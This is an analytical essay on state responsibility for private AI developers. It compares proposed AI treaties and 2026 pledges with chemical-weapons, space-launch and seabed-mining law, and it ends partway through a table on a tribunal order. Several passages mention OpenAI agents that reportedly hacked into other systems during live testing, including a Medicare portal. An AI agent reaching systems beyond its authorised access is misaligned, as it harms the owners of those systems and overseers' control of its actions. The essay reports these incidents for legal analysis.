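Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, requires all states to adopt and enforce effective laws that bar non-state actors from making, possessing or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control the materials used to make them. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so the duty binds every UN member, including those that never joined the weapons treaties. A committee receives reports from governments and helps match those that need assistance with those that can offer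 it. The committee has no inspectors and does not rule on whether anyone is in breach.

A resolution of this kind could create a worldwide duty to legislate on AI without waiting for each country to ratify a treaty. But either the United States or China could veto it, and both have large AI industries. Without inspections, other states would know little more than what each government chose to report.

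### What a law on training runs would have to define

Suppose an AI treaty copied clause (a) and required each party to make it a crime to train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations. The drafters of the national law would first have to decide what counts as one training run. A developer might use 9 × 10²³ operations to train a base model, then another 4 × 10²³ to improve it. Each figure is below the cap, but the total of 1.3 × 10²⁴ is above it. The simplest rule would count every operation that contributed to the final model, which would also cover a company that splits one run into several.

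Counting this way creates a problem when different people do the work. A university that downloads someone else's base model and adds the last 2 × 10²³ operations may exceed the limit without knowing how much computing the original developer used. The law would need a mental element, such as knowledge or recklessness, or a duty on whoever releases a model to state the total computing used to train it. It would also have to settle whether operations used to generate training data count, and who is liable besides the company. Those who could be held liable include the executive who approved the run, the engineer who started it and the cloud provider that noticed it but did not report it.

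The Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons largely by purpose. A toxic chemical is a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted use and held in types and quantities that fit that use. Trapp points out that this makes the treaty future-proof, because it covers chemicals that nobody has yet discovered. A purpose test would work less well for AI, because a general model has no single use and almost every developer could truthfully say it was training one for commercial reasons. A breach of a numerical cap on training computation is easier to prove, but the cap will become outdated as developers learn to get more out of each operation.

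A cap would also reduce the problem that arose in Bond. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, one chip would take about 79 years to reach 10²⁴, so nobody will commit the offence at home by accident. But the draft by Scher and colleagues also has a lower threshold of 10²², above which a run would need approval, and eight such chips could reach it in just over a month. An offence set at that level could apply to a small firm or a graduate student, and a court might well try to read it narrowly. Administrative penalties would be more suitable there, with prison reserved for large runs and deliberate deception. Legislators who want the offence to cover both large and small runs should say so plainly.

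The cap will need updating, and national laws can take years to catch up, as they have under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Changes to Schedule 1 took effect for all parties in June 2020. By July 2025, according to the OPCW, only 82 of the 193 had carried them into national law or had a law that adjusted automatically, and another 12 were working on it. The rest had not amended their laws or had not told the OPCW that they had. Kiribati avoided this problem because its act, available on the legal database PacLII, defines the convention as including any amendments that become binding on the country "from time to time". An AI law could refer to the treaty's current threshold in the same way. Some legislatures would object to letting an international body change the scope of a crime, so the law should at least require the government to publish each change before anyone can be prosecuted under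 it.

The law would have to cover more than training. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans keeping and transferring weapons as well as making them. A law that punished only training would leave a company free to sell the model once it had paid the fine, and a model is far easier to copy than a nerve agent. The law should therefore forbid knowingly holding or passing on an unlawfully trained model, and let courts order every copy deleted. It should also expressly bind government laboratories, to avoid the omission Dorn and Scott found in Article VII.

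### Laws on paper

A government can pass an excellent law and never enforce it, so the OPCW's figures on national laws may be weak evidence of enforcement. The figures also rest on what governments report about themselves, and when a government does not reply, the OPCW generally leaves its earlier entry unchanged. In 2025, 136 parties replied, and some described less complete laws than they had reported before, partly because their officials had not kept good records.

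The OPCW's list of states with complete laws includes Russia and Sudan, but the United Kingdom still has concerns about both. In the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, the United Kingdom called Russia the gravest threat to the convention and accused it of poisoning people with nerve agents and using riot control agents on the battlefield in Ukraine. The United Kingdom also called on Sudan to investigate allegations of chemical weapons use there.

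But these are accusations against governments and their forces, and Article VII was unlikely to restrain a government that had decided to break the treaty. Penal laws are meant to let a government that intends to comply stop private groups from doing what the treaty bans. In 1994, Japan had capable police and some of the evidence, but no law against making chemical weapons. A complete law therefore shows that a state can act against a company, but other evidence is needed to show whether it does.

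The number of prosecutions is a poor measure of compliance, because a country with none may have companies that obey the law or inspectors who do little. Inspections are more informative because they test what companies have reported, but they cost money. The UK government's *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026) supported restoring industry inspections to their earlier level of 241 a year. Several thousand plants are open to inspection, so even at that level most would go years without a visit.

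An AI inspectorate might do better, since there are fewer of the largest computing clusters than chemical plants, and their electricity use is conspicuous. The treaty could require each national authority to report every year how many clusters it registered and visited, what discrepancies it found and what it did about them. International inspectors could then revisit a random sample of those clusters. If a government reported 40 clean audits and the inspectors found false logs at five of the first ten sites, other states would have reason to doubt the remaining 30.

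## What AI agreements and draft treaties ask of states and companies

Governments have not yet agreed on an AI equivalent of Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires every party to apply the treaty's bans to people and companies. But there is now a treaty on AI and human rights, along with two detailed proposals for stricter regimes, and governments and companies announced three political arrangements in the autumn of 2026. These texts differ widely on who owes a duty when a private developer breaks the rule.

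| Text | Status | Who owes the duty | Who could make a finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework Convention on AI (2024) | Treaty, not yet in force | The state, which must "address" the risks | No court or inspectorate |
| International AI Organization (2023) | Proposal | The state, if it wants to keep its certificate | The organization |
| Draft agreement on superintelligence (2025) | Proposal | The state, which must "prohibit and prevent" | A council led by the US and China |
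| White House accord (September 2026) | Voluntary | The company, morally | No international body |
| Paris Call (November 2026) | Voluntary | Companies and governments, morally | Nobody |
| US–China incident channel (September 2026) | Announced | Nobody | Nobody |

### The Framework Convention's choice for private actors

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the EU, adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024. The United States, Canada, Israel and Japan were among the non-members that helped negotiate it, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The convention covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not limit AI training.

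Negotiators disagreed about how far the treaty should reach into the private sector, and Article 3 is their compromise. A party must apply the treaty to its public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For all other private actors, it must "address risks and impacts" in line with the treaty's object and purpose. Each party declares whether it will do this by applying the treaty's main principles and obligations to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures", and it may change its declaration later.

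The EU and Ukraine chose different options, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The EU declared that it would use its AI Act to apply the main obligations to private actors "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the EU. Ukraine declared that it would take other appropriate measures but did not specify them.

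A party that never made the declaration would be in breach, because making it is an obligation of result. Addressing the risks is only a loose obligation of conduct. If a company in state A harmed people with an AI system, state B would have to show that A's measures were inappropriate, which is hard when A has promised nothing more specific.

The convention would not help B with a secret training run, because Article 3 leaves out research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. OpenAI's intrusion into the Medicare portal comes closer to that exception because the company was testing its agent on the live internet, though the agent apparently reached no personal information. Article 16 is the closest the treaty comes to a ban. It requires each party to assess whether certain uses of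 AI need a moratorium or prohibition, but leaves the decision to that party.

The convention had 21 signatories by 15 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). It takes effect at least three months after its fifth ratification, and three of the five must come from Council of Europe members. The EU, which is not a member, ratified it on 15 May. The Dutch database showed no other ratification by mid-October. If that record is complete, the treaty cannot take effect before February 2027. Once it does, parties will report to a conference of all the parties and settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. The conference can make recommendations but cannot rule that a party is in breach.

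### Certifying jurisdictions instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues, proposes that states set up an International AI Organization to certify jurisdictions rather than firms or AI projects. The organization would check whether each state's oversight of AI met international standards, and the state would regulate its own companies. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They could also ban exports of AI chips to those jurisdictions, and the organization could make both bans a condition of certification.

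Civil aviation already works somewhat like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, audits how well governments supervise aviation safety. The United States also assesses other governments against the organization's standards. In May 2021 it downgraded Mexico because it thought Mexico's regulator did not meet them. Until September 2023, Mexican airlines could not add new routes to the United States, even if their safety records were good.

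Under such a scheme, state A would not automatically lose its certificate over one oversized training run. The organization would consider much the same things as a reviewer applying due diligence. State C from the earlier example, whose inspectors uncovered the company's fraud, would probably keep its certificate, while state D, which had a ban but no inspectors, would probably lose it. D could lose its certificate without anyone proving attribution or causation, or finding that it had broken international law, because it would only have stopped meeting a condition for trade. D's other exporters would also have a strong reason to press their government for a competent regulator.

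The import ban is the weak part of the proposal. So many businesses now use AI that a customs officer could not tell which goods "embody" it, let alone whether a model trained above the cap had helped to design a car. A workable ban would probably cover little more than models, cloud services and chips. Other countries could afford to stop such imports from a small state, but few would do the same to the United States or China, where most of the leading developers are. The proposal also covers only civilian AI, so a government could put its riskiest projects under the defence ministry.

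### The 2025 draft and the meaning of "prevent"

The draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute places the heaviest duties on states. Article I bars each party from developing superintelligence and requires that it "prohibits and prevents" such development within its borders and jurisdiction. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because another state could hardly prove that a company was building such a system, under Article II any development that breaks the draft's training limits without authorisation "shall be assumed" to aim at superintelligence, whatever the company actually intended.

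Besides the ban above 10²⁴ operations and the approval requirement above 10²², the draft limits post-training, meaning further training of an existing model, to 10²³. According to the commentary, this limit is for models older than the agreement. By mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴, and developers had released many of them openly, so nobody could take them back. But the wording of Article IV also covers newer models, so the developer in the earlier example would breach it. That developer stayed below 10²⁴ at each stage but used 4 × 10²³ operations to improve its base model, four times the post-training limit.

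The duty to "prohibit" is an obligation of result, since a party either has a ban or does not. The duty to "prevent" is harder to classify. If C has joined this agreement and the company uses fraud to get an oversized training run past C's careful inspectors, it is unclear whether C has failed to prevent the run.

There is a respectable argument that a state has breached its duty even if it tried to prevent the development. The duty covers "all such development" and has no qualification about effort. Article V, by contrast, requires parties only to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor the sale and aggregation of small numbers of chips, and a tribunal would tend to assume that the difference in wording was deliberate. The commentary also states that nobody anywhere can be allowed to create superintelligence "even once".

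C would reply that courts have read "prevent" differently. In the Bosnian Genocide case, the ICJ held that the duty to prevent genocide under the Genocide Convention requires a state to use all means reasonably available to it, not to succeed. The commentary to the ILC Articles likewise treats duties of prevention as usually being duties of best effort. C could argue that if a duty to prevent genocide does not require success, a duty to prevent a training run should not either.

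Other parts of the draft give C some support. Under Article IV, a party agrees not to "permit" any entity within its jurisdiction to exceed the thresholds, and a government does not ordinarily "permit" something it took care to stop and has not discovered. The same article requires a party that discovers an oversized run to report and halt it. If every such report were also an admission of breach, governments would have a reason not to report. "Prevent" would therefore probably not, by itself, make C responsible for a breach that careful supervision missed. But the opposite reading is plausible enough that a drafter should not leave the point to a tribunal.

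C might still lose on a less prominent clause, which requires each party to report every run above 10²² operations before it starts, including private runs, with the training code, the data and an estimate of the total operations. This duty is not qualified by effort either, and it reads much more like an obligation of result. In the example, C approved four runs that were really one oversized run. If C had passed the company's description on to the coalition, C itself would have made a false report, much like the state that declared the wrong amount of thiodiglycol. B would be wise to rely on the reporting clause and use "prevent" as a second argument.

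The draft would also make it less likely that a state fails through no fault of its own. American and Chinese inspectors must be present at the facility and approve any run above 10²² in writing before it begins. If they too had missed the fraud, C could cite their approval as evidence of its own care. A company could try to avoid the inspectors by using undeclared chips, but parties must keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a declared facility. At the chip speed assumed in the earlier examples, 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10²⁴. To finish much sooner, a company would need a much larger hidden cluster, and a government that failed to notice one for months would struggle to prove it had been careful.

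The draft's governing council initially has two members, the United States and China, and acts by consensus. It could presumably make a finding against C quite easily, but neither member would likely agree to a finding against itself. The draft also provides for "protective actions", and the commentary raises the possibility of disabling the chips of a party that persists in violations. A careful government should not have its chips disabled because a company deceived it. The drafters could require each party to take all measures within its power to prevent oversized runs, keep the strict duties to report and halt them, and let the coalition stop a dangerous run whether or not the host state was at fault.

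### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes four layers that companies are to set up: controls on dangerous capabilities, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the internal and external reports. The controls should also keep models from unintentionally hacking into other systems, as OpenAI's agents did that summer.

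The accord is not legally enforceable, although it leaves open the possibility that its measures will become law. President Trump, who also signed it, called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up one of its terms as "police yourselves". The accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe one testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*), so two companies could pass quite different audits. But the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop industry standards, which could narrow the differences.

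Trump's signature does not make the accord a promise to other countries. Britain made a similar argument at the ICJ in 1952, after Iran nationalised the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company. It claimed that an oil concession Iran had signed with the company in 1933 was also an agreement between Iran and Britain. The Court held that the concession was only a contract between a government and a foreign company. The accord is even less binding than the concession, because the companies can ignore it without breaking a contract.

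The accord could nevertheless hurt the United States in a due diligence case. The US government can hardly deny that it knew about the risk of unintended hacking by the end of September 2026, since its president had signed a document that mentions it. A claimant would ask why the government then relied on voluntary measures. The United States could answer that such measures are a reasonable start in a fast-moving field, and this answer would be stronger if the audits had taken place and officials had read the results. But under the accord the auditors' reports go to the company's board, so the government may not see them unless it asks.

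### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, France gathered governments and AI companies to endorse the Paris Call for AI safety and security. The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it, along with ten companies and four civil society groups, according to a Canadian government list reproduced in *Kanada, Fransa, Norveç, Microsoft ve OpenAI yapay zeka güvenliği bildirisini imzaladı*. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also names Japan, which took part in the meeting but is not on that list. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the Paris Call and the White House accord. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google, Meta and the governments of the United States and China did not sign the Paris Call.

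The Call sets separate commitments for companies and governments, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Developers are to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, let qualified outsiders evaluate the models, and have a way to shut them down. Governments are to clarify who is responsible for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm. The signatories also agreed to strengthen early warning and incident reporting, and to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a shared repository.

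Six governments have acknowledged that responsibility for cross-border harm is unclear, but they have promised only to clarify it. They did not accept responsibility for the companies' actions, and the text is non-binding. The French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or system of sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Florian Martin-Bariteau, a technology law scholar at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the text, but that without regulators to follow up "it will never work".

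The repository could help outsiders notice if a developer published nothing or if its results differed sharply from an independent evaluator's. They could embarrass the company, but no institution would be responsible for deciding whether it had broken its commitment.

### The US–China incident channel

After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced an AI dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the two governments described the channel in separate statements and used different names for the technology. Neither government has explained what counts as an incident, how the channel will work or which agencies will use it, according to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*.

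An agreement can be binding under international law even if it doesn't take the form of a conventional treaty. In a 1994 case between Qatar and Bahrain, the ICJ held that the signed minutes of a meeting were a binding agreement because they recorded what the two sides had undertaken to do. It would be much harder to argue that a binding agreement exists here, because there are two press statements and no published joint text. Even if that argument succeeded, the governments would be bound to set up a channel, but nothing published obliges either of them to use it when one of its companies causes an incident.

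The nuclear hotline, which some news reports used as a comparison, also began without a duty to notify. The United States and the Soviet Union set it up in 1963 but did not agree until 1971 to notify each other immediately of an accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. From then on, failing to notify breached the treaty.

A similar duty for AI would depend on companies. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He thought unauthorised access by an autonomous agent would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical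 or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Medicare intrusion would have met the trigger Triolo described, but it probably would not have counted as the serious harm Chan had in mind.

### Company pledges and state duties

If another OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal tomorrow, OpenAI would arguably have broken its promise in the White House accord to have controls against unintended hacking. If it then waited a month to tell anyone, it would also have ignored the Paris Call's commitment on early warning. But the United States made no promise to Australia in the accord and did not sign the Call. Australia could rely only on the disputed general duty from the Corfu Channel case, which does not require any particular test, audit or report.

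The company pledges contain much of the detail that the general duty lacks, and they could acquire some legal weight. Recommended technical norms can help show what due diligence requires. If the accord's signatories agree on specific standards and most leading developers adopt them, a claimant could argue that a careful government would have made those standards compulsory. This would take years of practice, though, and the prospect could make governments wary of endorsing ambitious standards.

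A treaty could turn developers' existing promises of controls, audits and reports into legal duties faster, by requiring each party to pass a law that makes its developers keep them. A state that failed to pass the law would breach an obligation of result, and one that passed it would still have to enforce it with due diligence. Some states support building an institution around such duties. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that 20 countries called on UN members on 22 September to explore a body that could set standards and "enable verification". The same day, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

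## States that vouch for private operators: space launches and seabed mining

A party to the Framework Convention on AI promises only to address the risks that most private developers create. Governments have gone further for two other private industries. Under space law, a state can owe compensation for damage caused by a private rocket even if it supervised the launch perfectly. Under the law of the sea, a state that sponsors a seabed mining company must supervise it, and an international body can question the company directly.

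### Private activities under the Outer Space Treaty

In 1962 the Soviet Union proposed that only states should carry out activities in space. The United States objected, since the American company AT&T had its own satellite, Telstar, in orbit that year. The two countries compromised by letting companies operate in space as long as a state took responsibility for them, and this became Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967.

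Under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, states bear international responsibility for "national activities in outer space", whether government agencies or private bodies carry them out, and for assuring that these activities comply with the treaty. Private activities need "authorization and continuing supervision" by the appropriate state, so a government must keep supervising an operator after licensing it. More than 110 states have joined the treaty, including every major space power.

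The Liability Convention of 1972 makes launching states liable for damage. A launching state is any state that launches an object, procures its launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. One launch can have several launching states, and a victim may claim full compensation from any of them.

A launching state is absolutely liable for damage its space object causes on the ground or to an aircraft in flight. The claimant must prove that the object caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. The state escapes liability only to the extent that the claimant's side caused the damage through gross negligence or on purpose. For damage to another object in space, the claimant must also prove fault. The rule is stricter for damage on the ground because people there have not chosen the risk and can do little to protect themselves, whereas satellite operators have accepted it. In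 2009 a working satellite owned by the American company Iridium collided with a defunct Russian one, and neither government is known to have claimed against the other.

The convention does not cap compensation. The victim's state presents the claim through diplomatic channels, normally within a year, and either state can ask for a claims commission if they have not settled a year later. But the commission's decision is binding only if both states have agreed to be bound.

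These rules also apply to private rockets. In January 2025, a Starship rocket launched from Texas by the American company SpaceX broke up, and debris fell on the Turks and Caicos Islands, a British territory. The US aviation regulator confirmed minor damage to one vehicle. The United States was the launching state, so it would have owed the cost of the repair even if neither SpaceX nor the regulator was at fault.

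### Cosmos 954

The best-known claim involved a state-owned satellite. Cosmos 954, a Soviet naval surveillance satellite with a small nuclear reactor on board, came down over northern Canada on 24 January 1978 and scattered radioactive debris across a vast, thinly populated area. Canadian and American teams spent months searching for the pieces.

The search and clean-up cost Canada about C$14 million. Canada claimed C$6,041,174.70 from the Soviet Union under the Liability Convention and general international law, leaving out costs such as regular staff salaries. In April 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million in full and final settlement, about half the claim and roughly a fifth of the total cost.

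The settlement is weaker evidence for the convention than its fame suggests. The Soviet Union did not admit liability, and the agreement did not mention the convention. The two governments also did not resolve their disagreement about whether clean-up costs count as "damage", which the convention defines as death, injury, and loss of or damage to property. Since the Soviet state owned the satellite, the case does not show whether a government would pay as readily for a company's accident. It does show that a claimant can get money without a long argument about how careful the other side was.

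### Licences and insurance

A state that must pay for private accidents has a strong reason to pass the cost on to the company. It usually does so through the licence, which can require the company to buy insurance and reimburse the government.

The American scheme, which Congress created in 1988, has three layers. First, the company must insure against third-party claims up to the maximum probable loss, which the regulator calculates for each launch. Losses should have no more than about a one in ten million chance of exceeding this amount, and the law caps the required insurance at $500 million. Second, if Congress votes the money, the government may pay for losses above the insured amount, up to another $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars (over $3 billion today). Third, the company is liable for anything beyond that. Congress gave the government's layer an expiry date and has repeatedly extended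 it.

France also makes the operator pay first, usually up to about €60 million, and the state guarantees the rest unless the operator caused the damage deliberately. These arrangements only divide the cost between a government and its own company. If the operator's insurer went bankrupt, the launching state would still owe the foreign victim the full amount.

Insurers and regulators can price the risk of a launch because they can estimate how often a given type of rocket fails, where the debris would land and how many people live there. Nobody has comparable figures for a new AI model. A regulator could still require AI developers to carry a set amount of insurance, but the amount would be closer to a political choice than a calculation.

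### Whether every private act in space is the state's act

Lawyers disagree about how far Article VI goes. The space lawyer Bin Cheng argued that it makes a state responsible for private activities in space as if they were the state's own. On this reading, Article VI replaces the ordinary rules of attribution, so a claimant need not prove that the state instructed or controlled the company. If a private company put a nuclear weapon into orbit, which the treaty forbids states to do, its state would be in breach at once.

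Other lawyers read Article VI as a duty to supervise, which a state breaches only if it fails to license or supervise a company properly. They point out that the article makes states responsible for "assuring" that private activities comply with the treaty, and that it separately requires authorisation and supervision. Those words would seem to add little if every private act were already the state's act.

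Cheng's reading fits the text better. A single phrase covers both government and private activities, and nobody doubts that a state is fully responsible for its own activities. The duty to supervise still has a purpose on this reading, because a state can breach it before anything has gone wrong. But no international court has decided which reading is correct. Even on Cheng's reading, a satellite company that fails to pay its suppliers does not put its state in breach of the treaty, because the treaty has no rule about paying suppliers.

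The two readings of Article VI lead to different results in the case of Swarm Technologies, an American start-up. In December 2017 the US communications regulator refused to approve four Swarm satellites because they might be too small for others to track. Swarm launched them anyway the next month, on an Indian rocket, and later agreed to pay $900,000. If Article VI only requires supervision, the United States has a good defence, since it required a licence, refused one and then penalised the company. If private activities count as the state's own, the United States itself operated satellites without the authorisation the treaty requires.

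The same question would arise if an AI treaty made each party responsible for "national AI development". In the earlier example, where the developer deceived State C's inspectors, State C would have broken a training cap on the first reading but probably not on the second. Drafters who borrow the wording of Article VI should therefore say which reading they mean.

### Sponsorship and the contract with the Seabed Authority

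The seabed beyond national jurisdiction, which lawyers call the Area, holds lumps of rock rich in nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, these minerals are the common heritage of humankind, and no state or company may appropriate them. The International Seabed Authority, based in Jamaica, controls mining there on humanity's behalf. Its members are 172 states, the EU, Niue, the Cook Islands and Palestine, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *2nd Part of the 31st Annual Session of the International Seabed Authority* (2026). The United States has never joined the convention.

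To explore the Area, a private company needs a sponsoring state and a contract with the Authority. The state must be a party to the convention, and the company must be its national or under its effective control. A commission of experts reviews the company's plan, and the Authority's Council of 36 member states approves it. As the International Seabed Authority (2026) explained in a court filing, the contract gives the company exclusive rights to explore its site for 15 years. In return, the company accepts the Authority's control, must supply additional information when the Authority reasonably requires it, and may not take part, even indirectly, in transactions that the applicable law prohibits.

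The contract is the main difference between the seabed and space regimes. No international body licenses rocket companies or can question them. A seabed mining company deals with the Authority in its own name and can sue it before the Seabed Disputes Chamber, a panel of eleven judges at the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea in Hamburg.

Nauru, a Pacific island state of about 12,000 people, sponsors Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), and Tonga sponsors Tonga Offshore Mining Ltd. (TOML). Both companies are now subsidiaries of the Canadian firm The Metals Company. According to Mondaq's *Deepsea Mining Companies Bring Landmark Claims Against The International Seabed Authority*, each company's contract covers about 75,000 square kilometres of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone in the Pacific.

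### The 2011 advisory opinion

In 2010 Nauru asked the Authority to find out what a sponsoring state would have to pay if its company caused damage. Nauru said it had agreed to sponsor NORI assuming it could limit the risk, and that a country like Nauru could not afford the possible losses. The Authority's Council asked the Seabed Disputes Chamber three questions, about a sponsor's obligations, its liability and the measures it had to take. The Chamber answered unanimously on 1 February 2011.

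The Chamber found that a sponsoring state has two kinds of duty. The first is to ensure that the company complies with its contract and with the convention. Despite the word "ensure", this is an obligation of conduct, and the standard is due diligence.

The sponsoring state also has direct duties, which it can breach even if the company behaves well. It must assist the Authority in controlling activities in the Area, take a precautionary approach, apply best environmental practices, and give victims of pollution a way to claim compensation in its courts. It must also ensure that the company assesses the environmental impact of its work.

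The Chamber held that a sponsoring state cannot meet its obligations just by signing an agreement with the company. It must adopt laws, regulations and administrative measures, keep them under review, and make its environmental rules at least as strict as the Authority's. One reason was transparency, since outsiders may never see a private agreement. A government that relied on confidential safety agreements with its AI developers would be open to the same objection.

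The Chamber rejected space law's approach to liability. A sponsoring state does not have to pay just because its company broke the rules. The claimant must show that the state failed in its own duties and that this failure caused damage, and the Chamber would not presume the causal link. A state that took all necessary and appropriate measures to secure the company's compliance is not liable.

### The compensation gap and sponsors of convenience

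These rules can leave victims unpaid. The company is liable for damage from its own wrongful acts, but it may not have enough money to pay, particularly if it is a subsidiary with few assets besides its contract. A sponsor that was careful owes nothing, and the Chamber refused to make it cover what the company cannot pay. The Chamber acknowledged this gap and suggested that the Authority consider setting up a trust fund.

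Governments have not closed the gap yet. A&O Shearman's *Deep Sea Mining In 2026* (2026) reported in April that liability and environmental compensation were still among the unresolved parts of the mining code, the rules for commercial extraction. Nuclear power treaties offer one way to close the gap. They make the plant's operator liable even when it is not at fault and require it to carry insurance, and some add public money from the member states when the insurance runs out.

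The Chamber also worried that if poor countries had lighter duties as sponsors, companies from rich countries could set up subsidiaries there to escape strict supervision. It warned against sponsoring states "of convenience", an analogy with flags of convenience in shipping, where owners often register vessels in countries with light rules and low fees. It held that the same obligations generally apply to developed and developing countries, but allowed some flexibility, mainly because the precautionary approach depends partly on a state's capabilities.

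A small government can have the same legal duties as a large one without having the same power over its company. NORI's Canadian parent has far more specialised staff than Nauru can employ. The convention requires more than one sponsor if a company is a national of one state but another state or its nationals effectively control it. Governments have never agreed on what "effective control" means in this rule, which is a different test from the one in the Nicaragua case. If the term means economic control, Canada might have to co-sponsor NORI, but if it means the power to regulate, Nauru's sponsorship is enough. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, delegates made some progress in July 2026 by treating control as a question of fact, but left the definition open.

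### The inquiry into The Metals Company's subsidiaries

The rules for commercial mining are unfinished, and The Metals Company has looked for another way to start. In March 2025 it announced that a US subsidiary would apply for permission to mine under American law. The following month, President Trump signed an executive order to speed up such permits. The US application covers seabed that overlaps the NORI and TOML contract areas.

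Nauru revised its sponsorship agreement with NORI in May 2025. The US application quotes a clause from the new version in which Nauru promises not to oppose or obstruct the application or any mining under it, except to defend its own rights or reputation. According to the application, Tonga was in advanced negotiations on a similar agreement.

On 21 July 2025 the Authority's Council asked for more information from contractors at risk of breaking their contracts. It urged the expert commission to look closely at any that might be acting, directly or indirectly, outside the convention's legal framework. In January 2026 the Authority's Secretary-General wrote to all 21 contractors, and each replied that it knew of nothing that might put it at risk. Two of them, NORI and TOML, added that the inquiry was unlawful.

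On 16 March 2026 the Secretary-General wrote privately to NORI and TOML on the commission's behalf, notifying each company that the commission had identified it as needing "specific attention to possible non-compliance". The Secretary-General asked whether the company had done, or planned to do, anything that might contribute to the appropriation of the Area's resources outside the convention, or anything inconsistent with its exclusive rights. A third question was whether any of this included sharing data from its exploration work with outsiders. The companies had until 31 May to answer.

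The question about data may be the most important. Nauru does not sponsor the US applicant, a separate company that has no contract with the Authority. If that company used data that NORI had collected under its own contract, the data would link the sponsored company to the American plan. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, Greenpeace told the Council in July that NORI's data had directly informed the US applications. The Authority has made no finding on this.

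NORI and TOML did not answer the questions. In April they asked which obligations they might have broken, what evidence the commission had and what procedure it would follow. The chair replied that the commission was not in session and could not respond until it met at the end of June, but that the May deadline still applied. Both companies then sued the Authority, in applications dated 30 May that reached the tribunal on 5 June. These were the first contested cases before the Seabed Disputes Chamber.

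### What the companies said about being singled out

Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI) argued in its *Application Instituting Proceedings* (2026) that the inquiry had already damaged its standing and its record of compliance. The commission's public report of 6 March did not name NORI, but a footnote linked to the US mining application and pointed to the passages that discuss NORI and TOML, so informed readers could work out which companies it meant. NORI also feared for its contract, which was due to expire on 22 July. In March the commission had recommended extensions for six other contractors and put NORI's off until its next meeting.

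The International Seabed Authority denied that it had singled anyone out. The footnote appeared in a passage about sponsoring states and linked to a public document on a US government website. The questions were sent in private letters, which became public only because the companies sued. The Council had also made clear that identifying a company for attention was a preliminary step, not a finding. The commission had taken the extension applications in the order they arrived, and NORI's was the last of eight.

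The Authority's argument about reputation is more convincing than the companies', since the parent group's own application had already connected the two subsidiaries with the American plan. Its argument about the explanations the companies requested is less convincing. They had to answer questions about "possible non-compliance" without knowing which acts had prompted the questions, although any reader of the footnote could make a good guess. TOML later told the tribunal that its main concern was the lack of a fair chance to respond, rather than being named.

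NORI had feared for its contract, but the Council extended it on 20 July. PINA, a Pacific news service, reported that the extension was for five years. Several governments stressed that it did not prejudge the inquiry.

### The order of 18 July 2026

The companies asked the Chamber to suspend the inquiry until it had decided their cases, to forbid any further steps, and to stop the Authority from adopting or publishing any findings. The Authority asked the Chamber to reject every request and make the companies pay the costs. The Chamber gave neither side everything it asked for, as its order in the TOML case shows (ITLOS's *Case Concerning an Inquiry by the International Seabed Authority* (2026)).

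The Chamber first had to decide whether it had jurisdiction. The convention bars it from reviewing how the Authority uses its discretion, and the Authority argued that deciding whom to question is discretionary. The Chamber accepted that it could not second-guess the inquiry itself, but it held that observing due process is not discretionary, particularly since the Council had ordered it "at every stage".

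The Chamber then found that TOML's claimed right to a fair procedure was plausible, which is all an applicant has to show at this early stage. The Authority had argued that a company could lose only revenue, which money can replace. The judges answered that money cannot ordinarily make up for losing the chance to take part in a decision. They noted the Authority's assurances that it would act fairly, but found them too general to remove the risk.

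| What the parties asked for | What the Chamber decided |
|---|---|
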